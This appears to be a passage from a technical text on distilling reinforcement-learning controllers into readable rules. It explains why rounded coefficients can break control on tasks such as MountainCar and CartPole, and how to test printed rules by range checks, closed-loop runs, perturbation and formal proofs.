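Many controllers receive the last few measurements of position instead of a velocity. Suppose the controller of the unit mass knows the position now and the position 0.02 units of time earlier. The earlier position is approximately x − 0.02v, so the rule x + 0.52v becomes

27·(position now) − 26·(position before)

The two positions are almost equal in every state, and the two large terms nearly cancel. At rest at x = 1, the terms are 27 and −26, which add up to 1. Changing either weight by 4% would therefore change the sum by about 1, which is as much as the sum itself.

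Rounding the weights to one significant figure gives 30 and −30. The new rule pushes against any movement but doesn't depend on position, so a mass at rest at x = 1 stays there. Lowering the first weight from 27 to 25, a 7% change, gives −x + 0.52v in the original variables, which pushes a mass at rest away from the target.

Changing the variables before rounding avoids this problem. If the rule uses the current position x and the velocity v, calculated as the difference between the two positions divided by 0.02, it becomes x + 0.52v again, and rounding it to x + 0.5v is harmless. Penalizing large weights during fitting also discourages pairs of large coefficients with opposite signs, though it may change the ratio of the position weight to the velocity weight.

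### Variables on very different scales

As in MountainCar, the same absolute error can matter far more in one weight than in another. If x is in metres and the velocity V is in millimetres per second, the rule x + 0.5v becomes x + 0.0005V. An error of 0.001 in the position weight changes it by 0.1% and has almost no effect. The same error in the velocity weight can turn 0.0005 into −0.0005, which changes k from 0.5 to −0.5. A mass that starts at rest at 1 metre then turns round at −3, 6 and −10 metres on its next three swings.

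### Systems that amplify errors

On level ground, the push can turn the mass round however far it has gone. Now suppose the ground slopes away from x = 0 on both sides and pulls the mass outwards with a force equal to its distance from the top. Beyond a distance of 1, the pull is stronger than the push, so the controller can't bring the mass back.

Suppose a coefficient error makes k = −0.01, and the mass starts at rest at x = 0.9. On level ground, it turns round at x = −0.927, so its swing grows slightly. The hill amplifies the same error beyond recovery. The late switch adds about 0.02 of energy, and 0.005 is enough to carry the mass past x = −1, so it runs away on the first swing.

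CartPole's pole also amplifies errors this way. If the pushes on the cart cancel out, a small lean grows about 27-fold in 50 steps (one second). The worst-case bounds on compounding errors describe the same kind of growth.

The inverted double pendulum, a cart balancing two jointed poles one above the other, provides experimental evidence. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues fitted ORCAID and Cubist students of many sizes to the same teachers. The errors below are mean squared errors on held-out states:

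| Student | Error | Return, % of teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| ORCAID, depth 2 | 0.019 | 43 |
| ORCAID, depth 3 | 0.012 | 103 |
| ORCAID, depth 4 | 0.010 | 93 |
| Cubist, 10 rules | 0.025 | 47 |
| Cubist, 50 rules | 0.014 | 61 |
| Cubist, 100 rules | 0.012 | 51 |
| Cubist, 120 rules | 0.012 | 69 |
| Cubist, 150 rules | 0.011 | 57 |

With an error of 0.012, a student's action typically differs from the teacher's by about 0.11 on a range from −1 to 1. Three kinds of student have that error, but their returns are 103%, 69% and 51% of the teacher's. Reducing Cubist's error from 0.025 to 0.011 raised its return by only 10 points. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say the returns are poor because small deviations in action have a large effect on the stability of the poles.

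Swimmer also has actions from −1 to 1, but it can't fall over. An ORCAID student on Swimmer had an error of 0.059, nearly five times that of the 120-rule Cubist student on the double pendulum, but it kept 90% of its teacher's return, a much smaller loss than the Cubist student's.

Each average covers only nine students, and the standard errors are large. ORCAID's standard error at depth 4 is 10 points, so its fall from 103% to 93% may be chance. For Cubist with 120 rules, one table gives a standard error of 7 points and another gives 14. The experiment also changed the whole student instead of only rounding its coefficients, so it is indirect evidence about rounding. But it shows that an unstable system can turn equally small action errors into very different returns.

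### Tests stacked in a tree

In a tree with a formula in each leaf, a small error in a test can change the output far more than a small error in a formula. In the two-rule MountainCar student, rounding the formulas to one decimal changes the push by at most 0.15. Rounding the inequality in the test can replace a push of 0.71 to the right with one of 0.92 to the left, a change of over four fifths of the full range of pushes.

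Any one of that student's three inequalities can select the formula, so an error in just one can change which formula is used. In general, the risk grows with the number of tests on the path to a leaf. If rounding flips each test in 1% of states and the errors fall in different states, a path with seven tests leads to the wrong leaf in 7% of states. A flip near the top of the tree also sends the state into a different branch, where all the later tests are different.

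A flipped test does little harm if the formulas on both sides give nearly the same action at the boundary. For example, in a student that reproduces a ramp between two constant pushes, neighboring formulas give the same push at each end of the ramp, so moving a boundary slightly changes the push only slightly. Methods that fit each leaf separately don't guarantee this agreement. An engineer can check for it by comparing the two formulas at states on each boundary.

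### Controllers that are robust to everything except their own coefficients

Control engineers debated fragile coefficients long before neural networks were distilled. Robust control methods design controllers that keep working when the real system, called the plant, differs from its mathematical model. *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) examined controllers designed with four standard methods for optimal and robust control. It showed that vanishingly small changes to the controllers' own coefficients could make the closed loop unstable. The fragile designs usually also had very small gain and phase margins, meaning the loop could tolerate only very small changes in the strength or timing of the feedback.

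One of their examples is a plant with the transfer function (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2), a compact way of writing its equation of motion. No fixed multiple of the measurement can stabilise this plant, so the controller needs internal memory. A simple family of controllers that can do it is a(s + 1)/(s − 7), where a is the gain. Deviations then behave like e^(rt), where r is −1 or a solution of

r² + (a − 9)·r + (14 − a) = 0

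They die out only if both brackets are positive, so a must be between 9 and 14. With a = 12, the gain can rise by 17% or fall by 25% before the loop becomes unstable. A designer who cares only about increases would choose a value just above 9. With a = 9.01, the gain can rise by 55%, but a fall of just over 0.1% makes the loop unstable.

The controller in the original example is more complicated but has the same fault. It was designed to tolerate the largest possible increase in gain, and it could take an increase of 3.5 times. In the version Keel and Bhattacharyya analysed, a 0.08% fall in gain destabilised it. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, report that this version contained a calculation error. The corrected controller still becomes unstable if its coefficients change by 0.14%. A controller designed for the same plant to tolerate both increases and decreases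 in gain can take coefficient changes of 14.2%. The tradeoff is that it tolerates a gain increase of only 50%.

Moreira and Basilio also object to how Keel and Bhattacharyya measured fragility. In another example, a controller for a magnetic suspension, the original measure implied that the coefficients could change by only about 10⁻¹³ percent. That measure treats the coefficients as a vector and divides the length of the smallest destabilising change by the length of that vector. The coefficients run from about a thousand to nearly 10¹⁸, so the largest ones determine the vector's length. The smallest destabilising change has a length of about 1,179, which is tiny compared with 10¹⁸, but nearly all of it falls on a coefficient of 1,468, changing it by 80%. When Moreira and Basilio limited every coefficient to the same percentage change, the controller tolerated changes of up to 6.58%.

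In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Makila objected that the problem was already well known, that the examples were badly chosen, and that either a different optimisation criterion or a different implementation would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four points. Paattilammi and Makila (1999), in *Fragility and robustness*, again traced fragility to careless choices of criterion and of how the controller is written. However, Makila (2001), in *On stability, robustness and fragility*, acknowledged that for certain problems some standard ways of writing a controller can leave almost no tolerance for coefficient errors. He, Rao and colleagues, in *Fragility and robustness of the control system*, blame design methods that ignore stability margins.

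Fragility is a real problem when the design criterion doesn't account for it, as the corrected controller's limit of 0.14% shows. But the critics make a good case that robust design doesn't have to produce fragile controllers, and that the most extreme figures came from the way fragility was measured. Distilled rules face the same risk, because neither a teacher's return nor a student's fidelity directly measures tolerance of coefficient errors. The critics' objection about implementation also applies to these rules, since rewriting 27·(position now) − 26·(position before) in terms of position and velocity makes the same rule much easier to round.

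### What makes a rule tolerant

A tolerant rule has wide margins in the states that matter. For the unit mass, these are the high-speed states near x = 0, where the rule removes energy. At x = 0 and v = −1.33, the sum for k = 0.04 is −0.053, and lowering k by 0.04 brings it to zero. For k = 0.5 the sum is −0.67, so k can fall by almost 0.5 before the action changes. Both rules have a margin of 1 when the mass is at rest at x = 1, but that margin does not protect the damping. Averaging the margins over all recorded states can therefore hide the few narrow ones that the motion depends on.

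The coefficient change a rule can tolerate also depends on how much return a wrong action near the boundary loses. Suppose the difference between the two actions' values is zero on the boundary and rises linearly to 1 at a distance of 0.1, and each strip of width 0.01 contains 1% of the states the system visits. Shifting the boundary by 0.01 flips 1% of the actions, at an average loss of 0.05 each, or 0.0005 per step. Shifting it by 0.1 flips 10%, at an average loss of 0.5 each, or 0.05 per step, so a shift ten times as large loses a hundred times as much return.

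This calculation holds only if the values stay nearly equal for some distance on both sides of the boundary. That condition can fail when the unit mass takes the fastest route to the target. A mass that starts at x = 1 and switches 1% too late stops 0.02 beyond the target. If the return measures the time until the mass is at rest exactly at x = 0, the mass has to go back, which raises the total time from 2 units to 2.30, or 15%. If stopping within 0.05 of the target is good enough, the late switch hardly matters. The values are also calculated as if the teacher takes over after one wrong action, so they understate the harm from a student that makes the same mistake on every swing.

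Feedback can correct errors if the changed rule still pushes the system back towards its target. Every positive k eventually brings the unit mass to rest, so an engineer can double or halve k = 0.5 and still have a working controller. The coefficients of the three CartPole rules can also vary, which is why their different position weights all balance the pole. Sliding also gives some protection against model errors. If the motor is 20% weaker than expected, the mass still follows the line x = −kv once its speed is below 0.8k. But feedback needs enough force and time to act, and on the hill it has neither once the mass is more than 1 from the top and moving outwards.

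## Testing the written rule against the original controller

The tests should use the rule exactly as printed, including its rounded constants, the units of its inputs, the action that goes with each sign and, for numbered actions, the method that converts the output to a whole number. The safest procedure is to type the rule from the page into a new program and run every test on that program, because testing the fitted model still in the computer's memory can't reveal a misprint or a missing unit conversion. The easiest test takes two sums on paper, and the hardest takes a mathematical proof and a model of the system.

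### Range check

A rule that chooses between two actions by the sign of a weighted sum must be able to produce both signs within the range of possible states. The sum is largest when every variable with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every variable with a negative weight is at its lower limit, and smallest when these limits are reversed. If the largest and smallest sums have the same sign, the rule always gives the same action.

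For the MountainCar rules that Li and colleagues printed, the position runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and the velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. The values below are not in their paper, but follow from the printed constants and those limits:

| Teacher | Push left if this is positive | Largest value | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.013p − v + 0.0033 | 0.081 | −0.082 |
| PPO | 0.35p − v − 0.3 | −0.020 | −0.790 |
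| A2C | 0.003p − v − 0.12 | −0.048 | −0.194 |

The PPO and A2C rules therefore push right in every possible state. A car that does this never reaches the flag, wherever it starts. If the steps are treated as smooth motion, a car that starts at rest at p₀ and always pushes right satisfies

v²/2 = 0.001·(p − p₀) − 0.000833·(sin 3p − sin 3p₀)

The first term is the energy the engine has supplied, and the second is the energy the climb has taken. The car stops and rolls back where the two are equal:

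| Start | Engine supplies by the flag | Climb to the flag takes | Car turns back at |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.00110 | 0.00164 | −0.15 |
| −0.5 | 0.00100 | 0.00166 | −0.27 |
| −0.4 | 0.00090 | 0.00161 | −0.37 |

The shortfall is smallest at −0.6, but even there the engine supplies only two thirds of the energy the climb needs. Further swings don't help, because a constant push to the right takes away as much energy on the way left as it adds on the way right. Both rules would score −200 in every episode.

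Li and colleagues nevertheless report that both rules beat their teachers over ten episodes. The lowest label on the return axis of their chart is −180, so the rules they ran evidently reached the flag in at least some episodes. The printed rules can't be the ones they tested, unless they measured position and velocity in different units from Gymnasium's.

Rounding errors are too small to explain the difference, as calculated in the section on rounding. Rescaling both variables to run from 0 to 1 doesn't explain it either, because the A2C rule would still never push left. The PPO rule would push left only when the car is beyond p = 0.34 and rolling left at more than 0.063.

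Standardised inputs would explain it. The invented MountainCar log from the section on fitting has means of −0.4 for position and 0.002 for velocity, with spreads of 0.3 and 0.02. If the printed constants apply to variables standardised with those figures, the A2C rule switches at a velocity of about −0.0004, which is almost exactly "push the way you are moving", and the car doesn't get stuck from any start. With the same standardisation, the PPO rule switches at about −0.004 when p = −0.386, the centre of the car's swing under a constant push right, and the car gets stuck from roughly 14% of starts. The DQN rule works with either raw or standardised inputs.

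The only evidence for this explanation is that it fits. Li and colleagues don't mention standardising, and they say their boundaries lie in the original state space. A misprint is also possible. The project page, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values*, prints the PPO rule with the same constants, but those may be copied from the paper. *ReShap* reprints only the CartPole rules, so it doesn't help with MountainCar. Anyone using the MountainCar rules should compare the constants with the journal version and then run them. The mismatch shows that the printed rules contain an error or lack a conversion, but it doesn't show that the rules failed in the original experiment.

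A rule can pass the range check and still never produce one of its actions. If the offset in the PPO rule were −0.27, the sum would reach a maximum of +0.01, but it would be positive only beyond p = 0.57, and the episode ends at p = 0.5. Using the range of states from recorded runs avoids this problem.

The same arithmetic can show that a rule gives too little weight to an important variable. According to *ReShap*, vertical velocity has the largest Shapley values for all three of its LunarLander teachers. Yet its linear formula for the DQN teacher gives vertical velocity a weight of −0.0293, so falling at 0.5 instead of hovering changes the output by only 0.015. Height has a weight of −1.19, so a height of 1.374 changes the output by 1.64. For an upright craft with no sideways motion and its legs off the ground, the formula fires the main engine at any height below about 0.57, whether the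 craft is falling fast or rising. This is a likely reason the student's return was −1,471% of the teacher's.

### Agreement on visited states

The next test compares the rule's action with the teacher's in each recorded state. It needs only a log, not a simulator. The states should come from episodes that were not used to fit the rule, and calculating the agreement separately for each of the teacher's actions helps.

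The always-right rules show how overall agreement with the teacher can hide a rule's failure. Suppose the teacher pushes in the direction the car is moving. Under the smooth-motion approximation, if the car starts at −0.5, the teacher pushes right for about 38 steps, left for 47 and right for 39 before the car reaches the flag. A rule that always pushes right agrees with the teacher in 77 of these 124 states, or 62%, but can't do the task at all. Calculating agreement separately for each direction reveals the problem, because the rule matches all of the right pushes and none of the left ones.

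For a tree, an engineer can make the same check leaf by leaf. In the printed Ms. Pac-Man tree from *ReShap*, one leaf covers 76,141 recorded states. The teacher chose the leaf's action in 75,899 of them, or 99.7%. An engineer can't tell from this percentage whether the other 242 states are harmless or are the ones where Ms. Pac-Man has to turn away from a ghost.

The clearest published example of the difference between agreement and return comes from the same paper. For the LunarLander DQN teacher, the results were:

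| Student | Agreement with the teacher | Return, % of teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6 |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4 |

The student that copied the teacher more closely earned less than half of the teacher's return, while the other student earned almost twice as much. *ReShap* therefore uses return as its main measure and agreement with the teacher as a secondary one. This case may be extreme, since the paper ranks this teacher among its weaker ones, but the problem is not limited to poor teachers or discrete actions. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues saw the same mismatch between action error and return on continuous tasks.

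An engineer with a simulator can measure how much each disagreement between the teacher and the student affects the return. For each state where they disagree, the engineer starts two runs from that state, one with the teacher's action and one with the student's, and lets the teacher control every later step in both. The teacher's return minus the student's is the loss from that single disagreement. The engineer can then inspect the states with the largest losses by hand. This test doesn't measure the cumulative effect of a mistake that the student repeats, so it doesn't replace a run in which the student has control throughout.

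### Whether a better student is a faithful one

*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that an explanation should preserve an agent's reward as well as match its actions, because the agent's purpose is to earn reward. Its method, "RL interpreting RL", trains the explanation with reinforcement learning because ordinary gradient training can't connect the actions to the rewards. In tests on Atari games and Duckietown, a driving simulator, the explanations kept the return consistent. They identify the features an agent relies on rather than giving threshold rules, but the argument applies to rules too.

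Preserving return is a sensible test if the rule will replace the teacher, but a weak one if the rule is meant to describe the teacher, because very different controllers can earn the same return. All three CartPole rules score 500, so we can't tell from the score which teacher a rule describes.

A student that does much better than its teacher is a good replacement for it but a doubtful explanation of it. The logistic regression on LunarLander chose a different action from its teacher in 27% of states. Anyone studying its weights to learn why the teacher flies badly would be studying a controller that flies considerably better. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* reports a LunarLander tree that averaged 233, while its teacher averaged 149. Gymnasium's pass mark is 200, so only the tree solves the task. The study suggests that the teacher may have been overfitted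 and that the simpler student generalised better. If so, the tree leaves out the overfitted behaviour that safety reviewers would want to find.

When the purpose is explanation, a return well above the teacher's should count as a discrepancy, just as one well below it does. The states where a better student acts differently from its teacher are still good places to look for the teacher's mistakes, as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did with mirrored rules. With ORCAID, 61% of their attempts on Swimmer improved on the teacher, by up to 4.2%, but none on Reacher did.

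### Return in closed loop

Running the rule on the system is the most important test, and it needs far more episodes than many papers use. If a rule fails in a fraction f of episodes, it passes all n independent episodes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The printed DQN rule for MountainCar gets stuck from 3.5% of starts, so it has a 70% chance of passing ten episodes but only a 3% chance of passing 100.

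The same formula gives the number of episodes needed to rule out a given failure rate. After n successes and no failures, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the value of f for which (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05:

| Successes in a row | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If none of n test episodes fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is a good approximation for more than a few dozen episodes. If one episode fails, the engineer needs 473 episodes in total to put this bound below 1%. The engineer should choose the number of episodes before testing, because continuing until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

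Lopez-Miguel and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per student, which is enough to detect rare failures. An average over nine students shows how well the method usually works, but not how well any particular student performs. The student whose rules appear in print therefore needs its own result.

In a simulator without randomness, evenly spaced starts can test a rule better than random ones. A MountainCar episode depends only on the starting position, so an engineer can run 201 starts spaced 0.001 apart between −0.6 and −0.4. These are certain to find any failing interval wider than 0.001, or 0.5% of the range. Random starts would need 598 successes without a failure for 95% confidence that the rule fails on less than 0.5% of the range. The printed DQN rule gets stuck on an interval about 0.007 wide, so about seven of the 201 runs would fail. Those runs would be next to one another, which shows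 where the problem is. The number of runs grows quickly with more starting variables. CartPole has four, so ten values of each already make 10,000 runs.

An average return can hide occasional failures. The CartPole student in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* averaged 488 with a spread of 59, while its teacher averaged a perfect 500. The student's numbers would fit a controller that completes 96% of its episodes and drops the pole about 300 steps early in the other 4%. More frequent but milder failures could also produce them. The number of failed episodes should therefore appear next to the average.

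Small differences in average return take many episodes to detect. The MountainCar student in the same study averaged −102 with a spread of 11, and its teacher averaged −101 with a spread of 10. If the two controllers run from separate starts, each needs about 880 episodes before a one-step difference is twice its standard error. Running both from the same starts cancels much of the variation. If the correlation between their returns is 0.9, about 90 pairs of episodes are enough.

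Repeated testing causes another problem. The pruning method in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* tests the tree after every cut and accepts the cut only if the new return is at least

min(max(previous return − Δ, Φ), Γ)

Here Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is the lowest return acceptable at any stage, and Γ is the original return minus Δ. The Γ term prevents a lucky result from raising the standard for every later cut. For example, the graded-engine LunarLander tree has an original return of 236.5. If the allowed drop per step is 5% of that return and the floor is 70% of it, then Δ is 11.8, Φ is 165.6 and Γ is 224.7. After a stage with a return of 230.6, the next stage has to reach 218.8.

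The spread of that tree's returns is 95.5. If this is the spread across episodes, the difference between two averages of 100 episodes has a standard error of about 13.5, which is more than the permitted drop. Chance would then decide many of the cuts. The method can still find a good tree, but the return it records for the tree it selects will tend to be too high, because a tree with a lucky result is more likely to be kept.

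Searching for good rounded constants has the same effect. Suppose an engineer tries thirty rounded versions of a rule, each of which fails in 3.5% of episodes, and tests each version on ten episodes. About 21 of the versions will succeed in all ten. The engineer should choose one and test it again on new episodes.

### Changing the constants

A perturbation test shows whether a rule's success depends on digits dropped when its constants were rounded for print. The engineer raises and lowers each constant by its largest possible rounding error, which is half a unit in the last printed digit, and reruns the closed-loop test from the same starting states. Larger changes, such as 10%, then show how much error in the constants the rule can tolerate.

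For the DQN rule in MountainCar, the approximation from the section on rounding gives these results:

| Change | Starts stuck |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| Position weight + 0.0005 | 4.6% |
| Position weight − 0.0005 | 2.3% |
| Offset + 0.00005 | 3.2% |
| Offset − 0.00005 | 3.8% |
| Position weight + 0.0005 and offset − 0.00005 | 4.9% |
| Position weight + 10% | 6.4% |
| Offset − 10% | 5.5% |
| Position weight + 10% and offset − 10% | 8.4% |

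Rounding the position weight introduces almost four times as much uncertainty as rounding the offset, so an extra digit would help more in the weight. If the next digit is zero, printing the weight as 0.0130 instead of 0.013 would cut its rounding uncertainty to a tenth.

The last row shows why changing one constant at a time isn't enough. With k uncertain constants, there are 2ᵏ combinations of the highest and lowest values, so this rule has four and a CartPole rule with one weight fixed at −1 has sixteen. A rule with twenty constants has about a million, so the engineer has to sample them at random. Some intermediate values are worth including too, because the extreme combinations are not always the worst. Rounding the MountainCar rule to one decimal, for example, worked better than rounding it to two.

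The PPO rule for CartPole should pass this test easily. Changing every weight by 10% in the most harmful direction brings the position weight to 0.21, which is still below the limit of 0.42 set by the stability condition in the section on fitting.

With random starts, detecting a change in failure rate as small as 3.5% to 4.6% takes roughly 2,500 episodes for each version. With 2,001 evenly spaced starts, the same change would show up as about 93 failures instead of 70, without any sampling error.

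The same program can test errors in the sensors and the machine. A velocity sensor that reads 0.0005 too high has the same effect as lowering the DQN rule's offset by 0.0005, which raises the share of stuck starts to 6.5%. This sensor error is tiny, but it is ten times the offset's rounding error, so for this rule it would do more damage than the rounding.

### Proving properties of the rule

Running a rule for more episodes still tests it only in the states those episodes reach. A formal proof can cover every state in a region. The range check is a simple example that uses two corners to prove that the printed PPO rule never pushes left. Proving what happens over time is harder because it requires combining the rule with a model of how the system moves.

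Readable rules make these proofs easier, which was one of the main reasons for developing VIPER. Bastani and colleagues proved that a VIPER tree for a simplified version of Pong never loses, that a tree for CartPole is stable, and that a tree for the Atari version of Pong is robust to small changes in the state. In simplified Pong, the ball travels in straight lines between bounces, so its motion is piecewise linear, like the tree. A solver can search all the linear pieces for a starting state from which the paddle misses the ball, and if it proves that none exists, the tree can't lose that game.

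Checking every sequence of actions separately soon becomes impossible. A rule with a single boundary chooses between two actions at each step, so there are up to 1,024 possible sequences over ten steps and about 10⁶⁰ over 200. Most of these sequences can't occur, and a solver can discard many early, but proofs covering many steps generally need a way to treat many states together.

For MountainCar, an engineer could divide the starting range into 2,000 intervals, each 0.0001 wide. At every step, a program calculates bounds on all the positions and velocities reachable from an interval. If the lower bound on position eventually passes 0.5, the car reaches the flag from every starting position in that interval, including those between the points of any grid. Near −0.407, some starting positions in an interval trigger the first left push and others don't, so a few intervals remain undecided.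 The bounds also tend to widen at each step, which can leave more intervals undecided even though the car would succeed from every starting position in them.

This method can also cover rounding error. If the program lets the position weight range from 0.0125 to 0.0135 and the offset from 0.00325 to 0.00335, a successful proof covers every rule that rounds to the printed constants. By the smooth-motion approximation, whether a car starting between about −0.404 and −0.410 gets stuck depends on the digits lost to rounding, so no proof about the printed rule can settle those starts without more digits.

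Another kind of proof uses a quantity that the system can't raise above a certain level. If reaching a given state would require more, the system can't reach it, and there is no need to follow the steps. The energy argument for the always-right rules works this way. Under a constant push right, v²/2 + 0.000833·sin 3p − 0.001·p stays constant in smooth motion. It is at most −0.0002 at any start, and the car would need 0.0004 to get over the steepest part of the hill. A fully formal proof would also have to bound the small error from treating the steps as smooth motion.

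Every such proof applies only to the model it uses. If the real engine were about 63% stronger than Gymnasium's, a car starting at −0.6 could reach the flag by pushing right all the way, and the proof of failure would no longer hold. A proof of success can fail in the same way if the real engine is weaker. The engineer can allow for this by using a range of engine strengths in the proof, but fewer properties can be proved as the range widens. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan to combine ORCAID's rules with models of the environment and check them against formal requirements, but their published tests consist of simulated episodes.
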